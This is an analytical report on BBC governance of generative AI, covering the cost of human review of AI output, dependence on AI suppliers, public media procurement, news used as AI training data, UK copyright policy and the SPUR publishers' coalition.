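Checking three bullet points is manageable, but the work grows with the amount of AI output. If each summary takes four minutes to check, 20 take 80 minutes and 500 take more than 33 hours. Agnes Stenbom Swedling, a researcher and founder of a media foresight lab, argues that human oversight doesn't scale as systems become more complex. In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, she adds that it can't work for personalised news that changes constantly, because no editor could read every version. She warns that journalists can become "moral crumple zones", a term Madeleine Clare Elish coined for people who take the blame for failures they couldn't control.

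Even at today's scale, checking AI's work can use up the time it was supposed to save. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call this a "verification tax". Rewriting a local report in BBC style can take about 30 minutes, so Style Assist helps only if reviewing its version takes much less. In a Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 UK journalists in late 2024, reported by Press Gazette, 59% of those who used AI every day felt they spent too much time on low-level tasks, compared with 37% of those who never used it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because journalists with more repetitive jobs may use it more.

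In their chapter, Jones and her co-authors similarly warn that journalists may have to answer for AI decisions they had little power to change. They recommend logging and assessing each editorial use of AI, modelling the risks to see which uses need closer oversight, and making clear who is responsible. This could make human review more efficient. If the logs showed many mistakes in court summaries and almost none in football commentaries, editors could move experienced reviewers to court summaries. A clear chain of responsibility would also place some of the blame on the manager who approved an unworkable number of checks.

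But a log doesn't correct a false sentence before publication, and it may be useful mostly after an error has been published. It can also make an organisation look more accountable than it is. Malik, Khorana and Dreher (2026), in *Governing diversity through AI*, studied public documents on AI and diversity from broadcasters and regulators in the UK and Australia, with At a glance and Style Assist among their examples. They argue that institutions increasingly ask people to trust standards and compliance systems rather than relationships of representation and accountability. Their evidence concerns how broadcasters present AI, not how well reviewers do their work, but an organisation could keep complete logs and still publish poor summaries.

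Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard for the BBC's present use of AI on finished articles, as long as managers limit the volume and give reviewers time. It would be much weaker for news that software rewrites for each user. Other newsrooms are also reconsidering human review. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (August 2026), 20 media managers explained how they were changing their workflows as human oversight came under pressure.

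### Whether Jones's research shaped BBC policy

The evidence that the research influenced BBC policy is mostly circumstantial, but not weak. The 2023 review came out four months before the BBC's generative AI principles, and the BBC R&D lead for responsible innovation co-wrote it. BBC staff also took part in the workshops behind it. The BBC later adopted restrictions, labels and human checks that address many of the same risks. The research team could easily have passed ideas to the people writing the policy.

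But the BBC had machine learning principles before the research at the corporation began in 2020, and it was tracking AI tools by 2022. ChatGPT also gave every large news organisation a reason to write rules in 2023. Inaccuracy and missing sources were widely known problems by then, so the BBC could have reached the same rules without Jones's research. The articles by Broadcast and IBC on the 2025 guidance quote the managers responsible and don't mention her work.

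Jones and her co-authors don't claim credit in the chapter either, and describe the governance group, the new roles and the tracking as developments they observed. Their recommendation that editorial guidance should cover AI appeared in February 2025, after the BBC had written such guidance. A policy draft that cited the 2023 review, or changed after one of the workshops, would be much better evidence that the research influenced the BBC. Much of the influence may have run from the BBC to Jones, whose advice to other public broadcasters may draw on what she saw the BBC do.

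## Whether the BBC can stay independent of AI companies

The BBC can write rules for its own staff, but not for the companies that supply its AI. In a 2025 chapter in a collection edited by D'Arma and colleagues, Jones, Jones and Luger describe one imbalance between public service media and technology companies, and another between journalists and the AI they use.

The BBC can't afford to develop many of its own AI models, so it buys them, licenses them or uses free versions. It employs technologists but struggles to hire and keep enough of them, because commercial companies want the same people. The suppliers decide how much the BBC may learn about their models. They can also change the models, the prices or the terms of access, as social media companies have done. Relying on technology companies in this way is called platform dependence.

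The chapter draws on research by Felix Simon, who found that newsrooms kept adopting AI companies' technology despite bad experiences with platforms and a fear of lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too difficult or expensive. High costs and limited resources left them few alternatives.

### Tools, infrastructure and intermediaries

How much this matters depends on what the company supplies. Newsrooms used CrowdTangle to see which posts were spreading on social media until its owner, Meta, shut it down. Reporters who relied on it lost a useful source of leads, but they could still do most of their work and look for a substitute.

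Infrastructure is harder to replace. Suppose a newsroom stores its video archive with Amazon Web Services and has built its search, transcription and subtitling around that company's software. If Amazon raises its prices, the newsroom would have to move the archive, rewrite the connections between systems and retrain staff to switch to a competitor, while continuing to broadcast.

A broadcaster can also depend on an intermediary to reach its audience. When someone asks ChatGPT about a flood, it compiles an answer from several news sites. The BBC may have sent a reporter there, but OpenAI's system determines whether the answer uses and links to the BBC's report. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. The ranking doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses the BBC less. A broadcaster that blocks AI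 companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, protects its work from unpaid use but probably appears in fewer answers.

Links to sources only partly solve the problem. The Reuters Institute found that a third of users consistently click through from AI-generated search answers, while 28% rarely or never do. Commercial publishers lose advertising revenue when readers stop visiting. The licence fee protects the BBC from much of that loss, but the BBC still loses direct contact with the people who fund it.

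### From limited knowledge to weaker editorial independence

Jones, Jones and Luger argue that a supplier's secrecy keeps a broadcaster from auditing a model properly. When the broadcaster builds the model into its daily work, commercial decisions made elsewhere begin to affect its journalism. The researchers warn that these choices become harder to question or reverse as AI becomes part of the infrastructure.

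Suppose the BBC licenses a model to summarise its stories, and the supplier later updates it. After the update, the share of summaries of stories about alleged wrongdoing that include the accused person's denial falls from nine in ten to six in ten. An editor who checks one summary against the article finds it accurate and approves it. The loss of impartiality shows up only across hundreds of summaries, and the editor has no reason to look for it if the supplier hasn't announced the update.

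The BBC could catch this without seeing inside the model by running the same 200 stories through the old and new versions and counting the denials in each version's output. But it still wouldn't know why the denials had disappeared, and each test is valid only until the next update.

The last step in the argument, from weak oversight to reduced independence, needs more evidence. Broadcasters have always used other companies' cameras and transmitters without letting the manufacturers make editorial decisions. The authors' concern is still reasonable, because a language model selects facts and words, which brings it closer to those decisions. But the chapter gives no example of a supplier changing what the BBC published, and it acknowledges that researchers disagree about how important it is to challenge platform power. It makes a good case that the BBC's independence is at risk, but doesn't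 show that the BBC has already lost it.

### Buying better and working together

The authors want public broadcasters to apply their values when they buy or license AI as well as when they build it. They don't propose contract terms, but some can be drawn from the example of the invented summary tool. The BBC could ask for notice before an update, access to the old version for comparison, enough information for an audit, and a practical way to move its data elsewhere. It could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no supplier could change it remotely, though that would require more of the specialists it struggles to keep.

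The logs and risk assessments that Jones and her co-authors recommend for editorial oversight would also help in these negotiations, because they could show how many teams rely on one supplier and what would stop working if it withdrew a product. Managers could then decide which contracts need an alternative supplier. Jones and her co-authors see this kind of knowledge as the start of a "counter-power" to the technology companies.

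They also recommend that public broadcasters share standards and resources to take a more unified position with suppliers. They point to work by the EBU, which runs a School of AI, and by the Public Media Alliance. In December 2025 the EBU set out shared principles in *Harnessing AI for PSM*, intended partly as a basis for calls to action aimed at AI providers.

The authors concede that none of this would reverse the companies' market dominance, but it might help a broadcaster get better terms or realise in time that it should leave.

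The BBC also has more bargaining power than most public broadcasters. It is large and well funded, and a supplier might value its name on a client list. A small broadcaster is more likely to be offered the standard contract. The authors recognise this difference and argue that it gives the BBC a responsibility to develop standards and resources for others. That would save smaller organisations some work, but a model contract won't help them much if their supplier refuses to negotiate.

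### How 13 public media organisations choose suppliers

Kate Wright's BRAID study examined how public media outside the BBC choose AI tools. Her team interviewed 13 organisations from five continents during 2024 and 2025. According to Journalism UK's *Public service media put security first when choosing AI tools*, the organisations prioritised data privacy and national security. Many faced a heightened risk of cyberattacks from criminals, terrorist groups or hostile states, especially Russia and China.

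More than half of the AI tools that public service media used came from the United States. Wright's report warns that the Trump administration's removal of risk-based AI regulation could leave American technology companies vulnerable to political interference. A decision in Washington could therefore affect a broadcaster even if it has a good relationship with its supplier. The share of American tools is only a rough measure of dependence, because losing a captioning app would cause much less trouble than losing a cloud service.

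Wealthier broadcasters tended to build their own tools or pay large technology companies premium prices to reduce the risks. Those with smaller budgets often turned to local start-ups, which cost less and supported domestic innovation. More money doesn't necessarily make a broadcaster more independent, because a premium contract may protect its data better while tying it more closely to one of the dominant companies.

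Wright's findings also show a practical obstacle to the cooperation that Jones and her co-authors recommend. Broadcasters were reluctant to discuss particular tools openly because attackers might use the information. Their informal conversations often left out lower-income organisations that faced threats from authoritarian states and could least afford to do all the testing themselves. Interest in a shared database of AI tools was growing, but its managers would have to warn members about weaknesses without revealing which broadcaster used which product.

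Her report recommends prioritising providers based in full democracies and regularly auditing privacy policies and where companies store data. It also advises broadcasters to watch for governments that use security as an excuse to interfere. This warning about governments is an important addition to the Westminster chapter, which concentrates on companies. A broadcaster that replaced a foreign supplier with one its own government preferred might become less independent. The BBC is not the only organisation with concerns about control, but a sample of thirteen is too small to show how common these problems are worldwide.

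### News as data for AI models

AI companies also want news from broadcasters, both to train models and to "ground" them, which means giving a model relevant material, such as a current article, to base its answer on. Once a company has trained a model on an archive, the publisher has little practical way to withdraw it. But the company needs new articles every day to answer questions about current news, which gives publishers more bargaining power.

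In November 2024 BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute held an expert workshop on the subject, which falls within the theme Jones leads at BRAID. Major news publishers took part, along with lawyers, legal scholars and experts in copyright, AI and natural language processing. They met under the Chatham House rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to identify who attended or who said it, so the public can't tell whether the BBC was there or what position it took.

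According to BRAID and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Journalism and generative AI* (2025), the workshop addressed three questions:

- What is happening in news publishing as AI companies use news as data?
- What concerns does this raise for publishers and for society?
- Which solutions or safeguards could support publishers and a sustainable, varied supply of public interest news?

Some publishers were already suing AI companies, while others were selling them licences. In UK Parliament's *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee warned that small outlets without licensing deals might struggle to earn money or reach people, while a few large ones became dependent on a handful of AI firms. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Such a deal could benefit the BBC but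 reduce the variety of British news.

When the workshop met, the UK government was considering a wider copyright exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material. The proposal would have let AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The government consulted on it from December 2024 to February 2025. The BBC attended a ministerial roundtable with Google, Microsoft and others on 23 July 2025, according to the UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025).

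Ministers have since dropped the proposal without choosing a replacement. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, covers four policy options and some alternatives. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the report's statement that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The firm saw licensing as the practical alternative, with no new law in prospect and no clear precedent from the courts. Publishers still want legislation. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, reported that news executives and editors asked the prime minister in October to back an AI transparency bill.

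### The BBC and SPUR

In February 2026 the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR. It aims to develop shared technical standards and a framework for licensing news to AI companies. SPUR doesn't sell licences on its members' behalf, so the BBC can still make its own deal or refuse one.

More than 40 members joined the coalition in October, including ITV News and The Economist (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). That took the total to more than 80 in over 20 countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*). The BBC sits on the board, which the owner of the Daily Mail joined in November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

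SPUR's most concrete work so far, its Content Telemetry Standard, addresses the shortage of information that Jones and her co-authors describe. The standard asks AI companies to track when they retrieve news, cite it or use it as evidence, according to Granger (2026) in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*. If they did, the BBC could see, for example, that an assistant had used a BBC flood report in thousands of answers but linked to it in only a few hundred. It could then use those figures to ask for payment or better attribution. But the standard only works if AI companies cooperate, and those that benefit from using news for free have little reason to.

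That can be difficult even when publishers are united, as they are in Denmark. Almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organisation, which goes further than SPUR. It has interim agreements with several search engines but no deal with OpenAI, which it is now suing. Its chief executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI didn't dispute having trained on Danish news but wouldn't pay for it. Collective bargaining has stopped OpenAI from signing a deal with only the largest Danish publisher, but hasn't yet made it pay.

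SPUR resembles the unified voice that the Westminster chapter recommended a year earlier, but it appears to have had other origins. According to Tobitt (2026), in *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping*, the founders began talking because AI companies were collecting their content without licences, and the head of the Financial Times had called for a "NATO for news". The BBC also launched SPUR with commercial publishers, whereas the chapter mainly discusses cooperation among public broadcasters.

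The coalition represents the BBC as a supplier of news, and doesn't give it any rights over the AI it buys. The same company can both sell AI to the BBC and use publishers' work. Google sells office software with generative AI, which BBC teams have to assess for risks, and also puts AI summaries of other people's websites above its search results. If the BBC demanded payment for its articles, it might be arguing with a company whose software it can't easily replace.
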